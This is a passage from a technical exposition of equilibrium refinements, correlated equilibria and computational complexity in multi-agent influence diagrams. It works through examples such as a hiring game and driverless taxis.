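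where $F$ doesn't depend on the other players' policies and $\Phi$ doesn't depend on player $i$'s. Given the summary, then, the details that a player discards say nothing more about the state or about what the others know, and their distribution doesn't depend on how the others play. Such details are no more than a private source of randomness. A player who makes use of them could get the same effect by randomising, so no equilibrium payoffs are lost. Tang and colleagues prove this for Nash equilibria and for sequential equilibria, a stricter kind that also constrains what players do in situations that never arise.

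Bob's memory of Alice's choice fails this test because its distribution depends on her policy. The robot's knowledge of the food also fails because it is information about the state. The condition therefore keeps the equilibria that Milch and Koller's method loses in such cases, but it lets players discard much less information.

Both conditions concern summaries that don't depend on the players' policies. Tang and colleagues leave open whether any policy-dependent summary can guarantee an equilibrium. They give a counterexample for one well-known kind, in which players condition on beliefs calculated from the policies and the information they all share.

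## Which equilibria survive stricter tests of rationality?

Nash equilibrium doesn't require an agent to choose well in a situation that never arises, because a bad choice there doesn't lower the agent's expected payoff. An equilibrium can therefore depend on a threat that nobody would carry out, or on a senseless reaction to a move that nobody makes. Game theorists call stricter tests refinements. Reinhard Selten proposed two, subgame perfection in 1965 and trembling-hand perfection in 1975, and Hammond and colleagues adapted both to MAIDs in 2021.

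### An empty threat

In the driverless taxi game, the second taxi chooses a hotel after seeing where the first has stopped. Suppose a taxi alone at a hotel earns 5 at the expensive one and 3 at the cheap one. If both stop at the same hotel, each earns 2 at the expensive one or 1 at the cheap one. The second taxi has four deterministic policies. The payoffs are shown below, with the first taxi's payoff listed first.

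| The second taxi stops at | First taxi at the expensive hotel | First taxi at the cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| the expensive hotel, always | 2, 2 | **3, 5** |
| the cheap hotel, always | **5, 3** | 1, 1 |
| whichever hotel is free | **5, 3** | 3, 5 |
| the same hotel as the first | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The three cells in bold are the equilibria in deterministic policies.

If the second taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, the first does best by going to the cheap one. But if the first taxi went to the expensive hotel anyway, the second would earn 2 by joining it and 3 by going to the cheap hotel, so it would earn less by carrying out its threat.

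If the second taxi always goes to the cheap hotel, it goes there even when the first taxi has done the same, and earns 1 instead of 5. This mistake is harmless in equilibrium, because the first taxi goes to the expensive hotel. The second taxi responds well to both of the first taxi's moves only if it takes whichever hotel is free.

### Subgames of a diagram

A subgame is a part of a game that the agents can solve without knowing how anybody behaves in the rest. In a game tree, it consists of a node and everything that follows it, provided that this doesn't split any information set. In a MAID, a set of variables forms a subgame if

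- it contains every variable whose decision rule, distribution or payoff table is relevant to a decision in the set, according to the graphical test, and
- it contains every variable that lies on a directed path between two of its members.

The first condition ensures that the set includes everything relevant. The second preserves the connections between members of the set, because fixing a variable outside the set would cut any influence that one member had on another through that variable.

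Variables outside the set may have arrows into it, and each combination of their values gives a separate subgame. A subgame is feasible if at least one policy profile gives its combination of values positive probability. A policy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if its rules form a Nash equilibrium in every feasible subgame. The whole game counts as a subgame of itself, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

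The second taxi's decision and payoff form a subgame for each place where the first taxi might stop. If the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second earns 3 at the cheap one and 2 at the expensive one. If the first taxi is at the cheap hotel, the second earns 5 at the expensive one and 1 at the cheap one. The second taxi must therefore take whichever hotel is free, so the first chooses the expensive one. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

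### Why a diagram can have more subgames than its tree

Hammond and colleagues (2023) consider a version of the hiring game in which the firm cares about the worker's degree but not their temperament. Suppose the firm gains 2 from hiring a worker with a degree and loses 3 from hiring one without. The worker's payoffs are the same as before.

The only subgame in this game's tree is the whole game. The firm still can't see the worker's temperament, so its two nodes after a degree belong to one information set, and the whole tree is the only part that starts from a single node and contains both. In the diagram, however, the firm's payoff no longer depends on temperament, so the worker's policy isn't relevant to the firm. The firm's decision and payoff form a subgame for each value of the degree.

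The equilibrium in which nobody gets a degree and the firm would reject everybody is a Nash equilibrium, and it is subgame perfect in the tree because the tree has no smaller subgame to test. It is not subgame perfect in the diagram, because a firm faced with a degree-holder would earn 2 by hiring and 0 by rejecting. The diagram's only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the hard-working get degrees and the firm hires exactly the people who have one.

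A subgame of a tree must also run to the end of the game, while a subgame of a diagram can leave out later moves. For example, if an agent's payoff depends only on its own decision, that decision and payoff form a subgame even when other agents move afterwards.

Hammond and colleagues prove that converting between MAIDs and trees preserves Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria in both directions. Every subgame of the tree has a counterpart in the diagram, so a profile that is subgame perfect in the diagram is subgame perfect in the tree. The modified hiring game shows that a profile can be subgame perfect in the tree but not in the diagram.

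### Small errors inside a block

Subgame perfection can't separate the decisions in a block, because a subgame that contains one of them must contain them all. In the original hiring game, any subgame that contains one decision also contains the other, the worker's temperament and both payoffs, so it is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium of this game is therefore subgame perfect.

Trembling-hand perfection doesn't depend on dividing the game. It supposes that agents occasionally make mistakes, so that every situation that could arise does arise with some small probability. For each action $d$ in each decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$, choose a minimum probability $\epsilon_d^{\mathbf{pa}_D} > 0$. In the perturbed game, agents may use only decision rules with

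$$\pi_D(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D) \geq \epsilon_d^{\mathbf{pa}_D}.$$

A profile $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all shrink to zero, and a Nash equilibrium $\boldsymbol{\pi}_k$ of each, such that $\boldsymbol{\pi}_k \to \boldsymbol{\pi}$. One such sequence is enough, so the profile doesn't have to be robust to every possible pattern of errors.

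Hammond and colleagues illustrate the definition with the cyber-attack game between two security agencies. Suppose an attack gains the attacker nothing. An agency loses 1 if both attack and 3 if only the other attacks.

| | Second agency attacks | Second agency doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First agency attacks | **−1, −1** | 0, −3 |
| First agency doesn't | −3, 0 | **0, 0** |

Mutual attack and mutual restraint are both Nash equilibria. But suppose each agency attacks by mistake with probability $\epsilon$. An agency's expected payoff is $-\epsilon$ if it attacks and $-3\epsilon$ if it doesn't, so attacking is strictly better however small $\epsilon$ is. In every perturbed game both agencies attack as often as they can, and only mutual attack remains as $\epsilon$ goes to 0.

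The surviving equilibrium is worse for both agencies than mutual restraint. Trembling-hand perfection tests whether behaviour is robust to mistakes, not whether the outcome is good. The result also depends on an exact tie in payoffs between attacking an agency that shows restraint and showing restraint too. If every attack lowered the attacker's payoff by 0.01, attacking would give $-0.01 - \epsilon$, which is worse than the $-3\epsilon$ from restraint when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005, so mutual restraint would also survive.

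Trembling-hand perfection can also rule out some subgame-perfect equilibria in a game without cycles. In another example from Hammond and colleagues, a warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly. A second robot sees this and decides whether to patrol, which lets it repair breakages but may obstruct the first. The second robot does best to patrol only when the first moves quickly, and the first then expects 2 at either speed, so both speeds are compatible with subgame perfection. If the second robot sometimes makes the wrong choice, moving quickly is strictly better for the first, because the error raises its payoff to 4 if it is fast and lowers it to 1 if it is slow. Only moving quickly is therefore trembling-hand perfect.

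### An agent's own mistakes

Hammond and colleagues state that trembling-hand perfection rules out weakly dominated policies in any two-agent game. These are policies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, such as restraint in the game with the two agencies. The claim holds if each agent makes only one decision, but it can fail if an agent makes several.

Suppose Alice and Bob each get 1 if Alice's letter goes out and 0 otherwise. Alice can keep the letter and choose later whether to post it, or hand it to Bob, who then chooses whether to post it. Keeping and posting it always earns her 1, while handing it over earns her 1 only if Bob posts it, so handing it over is weakly dominated. But if Alice is more likely than Bob to fail to post it by mistake, she does better to hand it over, even as both probabilities shrink to zero. Handing over the letter is therefore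 part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids this result. Each agent allows for other agents' mistakes but not for its own later ones, so Alice keeps the letter. Etessami (2014) points out in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* that a perfect equilibrium need not be quasi-perfect, or vice versa.

### The equilibrium without degrees

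The original hiring game has a family of equilibria in which nobody gets a degree and the firm would hire a degree-holder with probability at most 1/3. Suppose that a hard-working worker gets a degree by mistake with probability $\epsilon_h$ and a lazy one with probability $\epsilon_l$. The proportion of degree-holders who are hard-working is then

$$p = \frac{\epsilon_h}{\epsilon_h + \epsilon_l},$$

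and the firm should hire them only if $p$ is at least 3/5.

If both kinds of worker are equally prone to error, $p$ is 1/2 and the firm is right to reject degree-holders, so the equilibrium in which it would always reject them is trembling-hand perfect. If $\epsilon_h$ is 1.5 times $\epsilon_l$, $p$ is 3/5 and the firm is indifferent, so the other equilibria in the family are trembling-hand perfect too. If the ratio is any higher, the firm should hire degree-holders and the hard-working should start getting degrees, but an equilibrium has to survive only one pattern of errors to be trembling-hand perfect. The test therefore eliminates none of the hiring game's equilibria.

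It does eliminate behaviour that no pattern of errors could justify. In the version where the firm cares only about the degree, hiring a degree-holder is worth 2 to the firm, no matter who got the degree by mistake. The firm would therefore hire degree-holders in every perturbed game, which rules out the equilibrium in which no one gets a degree.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) is stricter, because it assumes that agents make mistakes that lose them more utility less often than mistakes that lose them less. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, define it as a limit, as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, of profiles in which every policy has positive probability and a worse policy has at most $\epsilon$ times the probability of a better one.

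Properness removes the equilibria without degrees from the original hiring game. If the firm hires nobody, the worker's expected payoff is −0.5 for getting a degree only if hard-working, −2 for getting one only if lazy, and −2.5 for always getting one. The last two policies must therefore be far rarer than the first, so nearly everybody who gets a degree by mistake is hard-working. The firm should then hire degree-holders, which gives the hard-working a reason to get degrees. The same argument rules out the other equilibria without degrees, since a degree always reduces a lazy worker's payoff more. Only the equilibrium in which the hard-working get degrees is proper. That is a good reason to expect this equilibrium only if the agents really are more careful to avoid mistakes that harm them more.

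### Which refinements must exist

Hammond and colleagues show that every MAID with sufficient recall (no cycle among any one agent's decisions) has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies. Solving the subgames in order finds this equilibrium. Such a MAID also has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, because the Nash equilibrium in the existence proof is a limit of equilibria in which agents are forced to make errors. In these MAIDs, any trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect, because the errors ensure that every feasible subgame arises.

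Without sufficient recall, there may be no equilibrium to refine. The version of matching pennies in which Bob forgets what he submitted has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, so it has no perfect one either.

*Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2016) restores existence by allowing more policies. An agent may draw a behavioural policy at random before play, then randomise during play according to that policy. Every finite game then has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, whatever the agents forget. If no agent is absent-minded, ordinary mixed policies are enough. In both cases, the agent must remember the result of its draw.

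Halpern and Pass prove a similar result for sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982 for games with perfect recall. A sequential equilibrium consists of a policy profile and beliefs about what has happened so far, even in situations that never arise under those policies. Each agent must act optimally given its beliefs, and the beliefs must be the limit of those the agents would hold if they sometimes made mistakes, as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero.

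An example from Piccione and Rubinstein shows why this is hard to extend to forgetful agents. A lone agent sees whether nature has moved left or right, then either stops and gets 2 or continues. If it continues, it forgets what it saw and must guess which way nature moved. Guessing "left" yields 3 if correct and −2 if wrong, while guessing "right" yields 4 if correct and −6 if wrong. The best policy is to stop after a left move, continue after a right move and guess "right", which earns $(2 + 4)/2 = 3$ on average. But once the agent has seen nature move left, it would rather continue and guess "left", for 3 instead of 2. It can't plan to guess "left" only after left moves, because it will have forgotten which move it saw by the time it guesses.

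Halpern and Pass therefore treat a policy as a commitment that the agent makes before play. Their first definition lets an agent revise its behaviour at one information set and at any later ones it can reach only through that set. The opposite policy, continuing after a left move, stopping after a right move and guessing "left", satisfies this definition even though it earns only 2.5. Their final definition rules that policy out by also allowing revisions that start from several information sets at once. Under this final definition, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and every finite game has a sequential equilibrium in the larger set of policies.

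### The cost of finding and checking refined equilibria

Finding a refined equilibrium is generally no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. With two players, both problems are complete for PPAD (a class of search problems that always have a solution but are believed to be hard). With three or more players, the difficulty depends on whether one wants a strategy profile close to an exact equilibrium or only one in which no player can gain much by deviating.

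Finding a point close to an exact Nash equilibrium is complete for FIXP$_a$, the class of problems that ask for a point near a fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic. In *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014) proved the same for trembling-hand perfect equilibria of games given as payoff tables. Etessami extended the result to perfect, quasi-perfect, sequential and subgame-perfect equilibria of game trees with perfect recall. For perfect equilibria, he treats each information set as if a separate player controlled it, which leaves the perfect equilibria unchanged, and constructs a function whose fixed points are equilibria of the game in which players make small errors. If it is enough that no player can gain much by changing strategy, the corresponding problems are PPAD-complete.

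*Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) studies a still stricter refinement. It shows that computing a quasi-proper equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players and that approximating one is FIXP$_a$-complete for three or more. All these results measure a game by the size of its tree or payoff table. A MAID can be exponentially smaller, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree may still be slow relative to the size of the diagram.

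Refinement can make equilibria much harder to check. Given a payoff table, one can quickly verify that a profile is a Nash equilibrium by trying each player's alternatives. Trembling-hand perfection is also easy to verify with two players, because a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's policy is weakly dominated. With three players, Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen showed in 2010 that verification is NP-hard, even for an equilibrium in deterministic policies.

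*Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (Miltersen, 2008) gives a short proof that starts from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether players 2 and 3, randomising independently, can hold player 1's payoff below some number $r$. The proof adds an action "out" for every player. Player 1 gets $r$ if anybody plays "out" and the original payoff otherwise, while players 2 and 3 always get 0. Everybody playing "out" is then a Nash equilibrium.

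If the other two players can keep the first player's payoff below $r$, then the first player prefers "out" when their errors consist mostly of the policies that do so, and the equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. If they can't hold the payoff down to $r$, then whatever errors they make, the first player has a reply that earns more than $r$ when both err and exactly $r$ otherwise. "Out" is then not a best reply, so the equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect. Verifying that the equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect therefore requires deciding whether there are errors that make "out" a best reply.

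*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) records Hansen's 2019 result that the three-player problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that verification remains NP-hard even if all three players have identical payoffs. Finding a perfect equilibrium of such a game is easy, since it's enough to pick a profile that maximises the shared payoff when everybody makes small errors. But that doesn't help decide whether some other profile is perfect. Testing a profile with one very small error probability isn't safe either, because the result may not hold in the limit. In some of these games, a profile that passes with errors as small as $1/2^{2^n}$, where $n$ grows with the size of the game, is still far from every exact perfect equilibrium.

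## What changes if agents can coordinate through a shared signal?

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent randomises independently of the others. In 1974, Robert Aumann proposed a more general solution, in which a shared source of randomness can link the agents' choices. A mediator draws a profile of deterministic policies from a distribution that all the agents know, then recommends to each agent its own policy from that profile. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

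Write $\kappa(\dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}})$ for the probability that the mediator draws the profile $\dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$. The condition is that, for every agent $i$, every policy $\dot\pi^i$ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative $\dot\sigma^i$,

$$\sum_{\dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}} \kappa(\dot\pi^i, \dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}) \left[ EU^i(\dot\pi^i, \dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}) - EU^i(\dot\sigma^i, \dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}) \right] \geq 0.$$

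Dividing by the total probability of the recommendation $\dot\pi^i$ turns the left-hand side into the agent's expected loss from switching, given what it can infer about the others.

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. If both give way, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one gives way, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. In each of the two deterministic Nash equilibria, one driver goes and the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, each driver gives way with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3.

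Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability among the three profiles in which at least one driver gives way, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to go knows that the other will give way, so going earns 7 instead of 6. A driver told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to go or give way, so obeying earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects 5, for a total of 10. No lottery over the Nash equilibria does as well, because no Nash equilibrium gives the drivers more than 28/3 in total.

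### Public and private recommendations

Fox and colleagues represent the mediator by adding a correlation variable $C$ to the diagram. It has no parents, and its value is the whole recommended profile. The agents' decisions remain decision variables because the agents can disobey. $C$ is a chance variable because no agent chooses its distribution, whereas an agent using a mixed policy chooses the distribution of its own private coin.

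If the recommendations are public, $C$ has an arrow to every decision. Each agent then knows what the others have been told, so the agents obey only if the announced profile is a Nash equilibrium. If the mediator at the crossing publicly told both drivers to give way, each would go. With public signals, agents can therefore achieve only the payoffs of lotteries over Nash equilibria.

If the recommendations are private, each agent observes $C$ only through an intermediate variable that contains just that agent's recommendation. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work out what the others have probably been told. The drivers can get 5 each only because their recommendations are private.

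### Recommendations that arrive one at a time

Under an ordinary correlated equilibrium, an agent sees its whole policy before play, including the parts for situations that may never arise, and this can give it a reason to disobey the policy. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which player 1 can stop and take 5/4 or continue to a second stage, where both players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both choose Stravinsky, and both players get nothing if their choices differ.

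Suppose the mediator tells player 1 to continue and tosses a coin to pick the concert. Continuing is worth 3/2 to player 1 on average, and stopping is worth 5/4. If the mediator names the concert only after player 1 has continued, player 1 follows both recommendations. But if player 1 sees the whole policy in advance and it ends with Stravinsky, stopping is better, because Stravinsky is worth only 1.

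Forges and von Stengel (2002), in *Computationally efficient coordination in game trees*, proposed sending signals in this way, and they developed the idea in *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008). Fox and colleagues adapted it to diagrams as the MAID correlated equilibrium:

1. The mediator draws a complete profile of deterministic policies before play.
2. When an agent reaches a decision, the mediator tells it only which action the profile prescribes in the current decision context.
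3. If an agent disobeys, the mediator gives it no further recommendations but continues to advise the others.
4. The distribution is a MAID correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying.

An agent that plans to disobey has less information than under an ordinary correlated equilibrium. The outcomes of ordinary correlated equilibria therefore remain possible, and others may become possible.

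### A job game with costless signals

Fox and colleagues show the difference with a variation on the hiring game in which signals do not directly affect payoffs. Alice is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. She sends Bob one of two signals, and he decides whether to hire her. Alice gets 4 from being hired if she is hard-working, 6 from being hired if she is lazy, and 0 from being rejected. Bob gets 10 from hiring her if she is hard-working, 0 from hiring her if she is lazy, and 6 from rejecting her.

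Fox and colleagues solve for the ordinary correlated equilibria by writing out 24 inequalities, but there is a shorter argument. Alice's recommended policy contains one signal for each temperament. If the signal for hard-working Alice gave a better chance of being hired, lazy Alice would send it too, and the same is true in reverse. So whatever policy the mediator recommends to her, Alice has the same chance of being hired whether she is hard-working or lazy. Call the overall chance $p$. Bob's expected payoff is then

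$$\tfrac12\big[10p + 6(1-p)\big] + \tfrac12 \cdot 6(1-p) = 6 - p.$$

Bob can guarantee himself 6 by never hiring Alice, so $p$ must be 0. In every ordinary correlated equilibrium, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 6.

Fox and colleagues add that Alice sends the same signal whatever her temperament in all these equilibria, but their inequalities also allow equilibria in which her signal depends on her temperament. For example, hard-working Alice can always send the first signal while lazy Alice sends it two-thirds of the time. When Bob sees the first signal, the probability that she is hard-working is then 3/5. At that probability he is indifferent between hiring and rejecting her, so he is still willing to reject her.

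With staggered recommendations, the mediator can use one of the signals as a password:

- It picks the password by tossing a fair coin.
- If Alice is hard-working, it tells her to send the password.
- If she is lazy, it tosses a second coin to decide which signal to recommend.
- It tells Bob to hire her if she sent the password and to reject her otherwise.

Hard-working Alice obeys because the password gets her the job. Lazy Alice doesn't know the password, and either signal gives her a chance of 1/2, so she can't gain by disobeying. When the mediator tells Bob to hire, Alice is either hard-working (probability 1/2) or lazy and lucky (probability 1/4). She is therefore hard-working with probability 2/3, and hiring her is worth $\tfrac23 \cdot 10 = 20/3$, which is more than 6. When the mediator tells him to reject her, she is certainly lazy, so he obeys then too. The expected payoffs are

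$$EU^A = \tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac14 \cdot 6 = 3.5, \qquad EU^B = \tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 6 = 6.5.$$

If the mediator gave Alice her whole policy in advance, she would know the password even when she was lazy, and would always send it. Hiring her would then be worth only 5 to Bob, so he would reject her. Alice is better off on average because she doesn't know the password when she is lazy. With more signals, the password would be harder to guess. If there were ten signals, lazy Alice would get the job only a tenth of the time, and the expected payoffs would be 2.3 for Alice and 7.7 for Bob.

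The scheme works only if the mediator can find out Alice's temperament. If the mediator relied on her word, a lazy Alice would say she was hard-working and get the password. In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the mediator doesn't need to know this. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) note in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* that such an equilibrium takes a single round of communication and doesn't require agents to reveal private information to the mediator.

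### Existence and computation

Every mixed Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each agent's policy independently. An agent learns nothing about the others' policies from its own recommendation, and every policy it might receive is already a best reply. Every MAID has a mixed Nash equilibrium, so every MAID has a correlated equilibrium. Fox and colleagues conclude that every MAID also has a MAID correlated equilibrium.

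If a game is given as a payoff table, linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. The unknowns are the probabilities $\kappa(\dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}})$, and the conditions are linear in them. The job game has 16 unknowns, one for each profile, and 24 inequalities. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium are harder to solve because they multiply different agents' probabilities together.

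The table can be very large even if the game has a short description. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published a method in 2008 for games with many players but few policies each. The linear program then has too many unknowns to write down, but a manageable number of inequalities. The method works on the dual program, in which unknowns and inequalities change places:

1. The dual has one unknown for each possible deviation and one constraint for each profile. It has no solution, because a correlated equilibrium exists.
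2. The method nevertheless searches for a solution with the ellipsoid algorithm, which repeatedly shrinks the region where one could lie. To rule out each candidate, it constructs a distribution in which the players' recommendations are independent.
3. After polynomially many steps, the region is too small to contain a solution. Some weighted average of the distributions from step 2 must then be a correlated equilibrium.
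4. A small linear program finds the weights.

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that this method requires the number of policies per player to be polynomial in the size of the game's description. Game trees and diagrams usually fail this condition because a policy specifies an action for every situation.

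Staggered recommendations avoid this problem because an agent can be tempted to disobey only at the decision it has reached, so there are far fewer conditions to check. In 2008, Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel used this property to find a staggered equilibrium of a game tree with perfect recall in polynomial time. Fox and colleagues extend the result to MAIDs with sufficient recall (no cycle among any one agent's decisions) and bounded treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and probabilities are quick to calculate when treewidth is small.

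Finding the best equilibrium is harder than just finding one. For two players with perfect recall and no chance moves, *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* describes all the staggered equilibria with polynomially many constraints, so linear programming can also find the best one. Unless P = NP, no such description exists for ordinary correlated equilibria, or for staggered ones once there are chance moves. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) shows that deciding whether an ordinary correlated equilibrium reaches a given total payoff is PSPACE-hard for game trees with several players, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

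### What swap regret has settled

In 2023, Fox and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether one could find an ordinary correlated equilibrium of a game tree or a MAID in polynomial time. Much of the progress since then has come from the study of learning. Suppose agents play the same game for $T$ rounds, and let $\dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}_t$ be the profile they use in round $t$. Agent $i$'s average swap regret is

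$$\max_{\phi} \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ EU^i\big(\phi(\dot\pi^i_t), \dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}_t\big) - EU^i\big(\dot\pi^i_t, \dot{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^{-i}_t\big) \right],$$

where $\phi$ is a rule that replaces each policy with another one wherever the agent used it. Now imagine a mediator who picks one of the past rounds at random and recommends the policies from that round. If every agent's average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by disobeying. The record of play is then an approximate correlated equilibrium.

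With earlier algorithms, the number of rounds grew at least in proportion to the number of policies $N$, which is hopeless for a large tree. Peng and Rubinstein reduced it to

$$\left(\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$$

when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and Yuval Dagan and colleagues independently found a similar algorithm. Since $\log N$ is polynomial in the size of the tree, the algorithm finds an approximate ordinary correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ is in the exponent, so halving it roughly squares the bound.

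Learning can't do much better. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, prove that in some trees with $m$ nodes, bringing average swap regret down to $\varepsilon$ against an adversary takes at least

$$\exp\left(\Omega\left(\min\{m^{1/14}, \varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\right)\right)$$

rounds. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the adversary fixes all the payoffs in advance. The result doesn't rule out faster methods that compute an equilibrium directly.

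*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* gives such a method for games with a fixed number of players and a fixed last step, where every player sees the current state. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$. The method works backwards from the last step and chooses recommendations so that a player who obeys expects almost the same payoff from a state, whatever is recommended there. A player who sees the whole policy in advance then has almost no reason to avoid a state, as player 1 did in the concert example. For game trees with hidden information, no method with this running time is known, even for two players.

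For exact equilibria, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, show that in a game tree with perfect recall, finding an ordinary correlated equilibrium is no harder than the problems in PPAD, the class that includes finding an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Find a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium.
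2. Rewrite each player's policy as a mixture of a few deterministic ones.
3. Select a small set of profiles and give them probabilities that leave every player's gain from every deviation unchanged.
4. Use linear programming to adjust the probabilities until no deviation gains anything at all.

For a tree with $N$ leaves, the answer uses at most $1 + N(N-1)$ profiles. Cheval and colleagues also prove that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the number of profiles in the answer must stay within certain limits, which grow with the square of the tree's size. Without such a limit, it is still unknown whether the problem is PPAD-hard or has a polynomial-time algorithm. Like the results on refinements, these results are stated in terms of the size of the game's tree, not its diagram.

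### Coordination without a mediator

Agents may have no mediator whom they all trust to draw the profile honestly and keep the recommendations private. The usual answer is that they can reach the outcomes of a correlated equilibrium by learning, with the history of play as their shared signal. Each agent needs to know only its own payoffs and that history.

This reply works better for the staggered version, which is easier to reach than the ordinary one. In a game tree, agents who use Peng and Rubinstein's algorithm approach the ordinary version without a mediator, but only roughly if the number of rounds is to stay manageable. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) credits Gabriele Farina and colleagues with learning dynamics that find the staggered version in polynomial time. Their agents minimise a weaker kind of regret, measured only against deviations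 that start when the agent's policy prescribes a particular action in a particular situation and then follow one fixed plan. In *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023), Farina and Charilaos Pipis give efficient dynamics for a type of equilibrium strictly between the two versions.

These guarantees apply to the record of play over many rounds and don't determine which equilibrium the agents approach. In the job game, the staggered equilibria include the ones in which Bob never hires Alice, so learning may not produce the payoffs of 3.5 and 6.5.

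Those payoffs also depend on Alice not minimising full swap regret. Her policy in each round specifies a signal for each temperament, and if she did minimise full swap regret, she would learn to send the hard-working signal even when she is lazy. If Bob minimised it too, their average payoffs would approach those of the ordinary correlated equilibria, which are 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob.

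## How hard is it to find an equilibrium, and does a sparse graph help?

The block-by-block procedure relies on a solver to find an equilibrium of each block, which is the hard part. When a block has more than one decision, no known method always does this quickly, even for two agents who each decide once. A sparse graph, in which each agent's payoff depends on only a few other agents, makes approximate and deterministic equilibria easier to find but helps much less with exact ones.

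### A problem that always has an answer

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. NP consists of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as whether a logical formula is true for some choice of true and false for its variables (satisfiability). "Does this game have a mixed equilibrium?" can't be hard in this sense, because the answer is always yes by Nash's theorem, but finding one can still be difficult.

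Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is also unlikely to be NP-hard, as Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1991. If it were, one could solve satisfiability by turning each formula into a game and reading the answer off any equilibrium. When a formula had no solution, an equilibrium of its game would be a short proof of that, because anyone could repeat the translation and check the equilibrium. NP would then equal coNP, the class of questions where every "no" has a short proof, which few theorists believe.

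Finding an equilibrium becomes NP-hard again when it must have some further property. Greco (2012) shows in *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* that even very simple extra requirements can remove the guarantee that such an equilibrium exists and make the search intractable.

### Following a line to its end

Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for search problems whose solutions must exist because a path has to end somewhere. Its central problem, End of the Line, works like this:

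1. There are $2^m$ points, each labelled with $m$ bits. Nobody lists them, but two short programs describe how they are connected. One gives a successor $S(x)$ for each point $x$, and the other gives a predecessor $P(x)$.
2. An arrow runs from $x$ to a different point $y$ if $S(x) = y$ and $P(y) = x$. Each point therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and cycles.
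3. The point $00\dots0$ has an arrow out but none in.
4. The task is to find another point with exactly one arrow, which is either the end of a path or the start of another.

Such a point must exist because the path from $00\dots0$ can't go on forever, and it can't return to a point it has already visited, since that point would need a second arrow in. But if $m = 100$, the path may have about $10^{30}$ points, and the two programs may provide no faster way to find its end than following it. A problem is in PPAD if one can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time, and it is PPAD-complete if one can also translate End of the Line into it.

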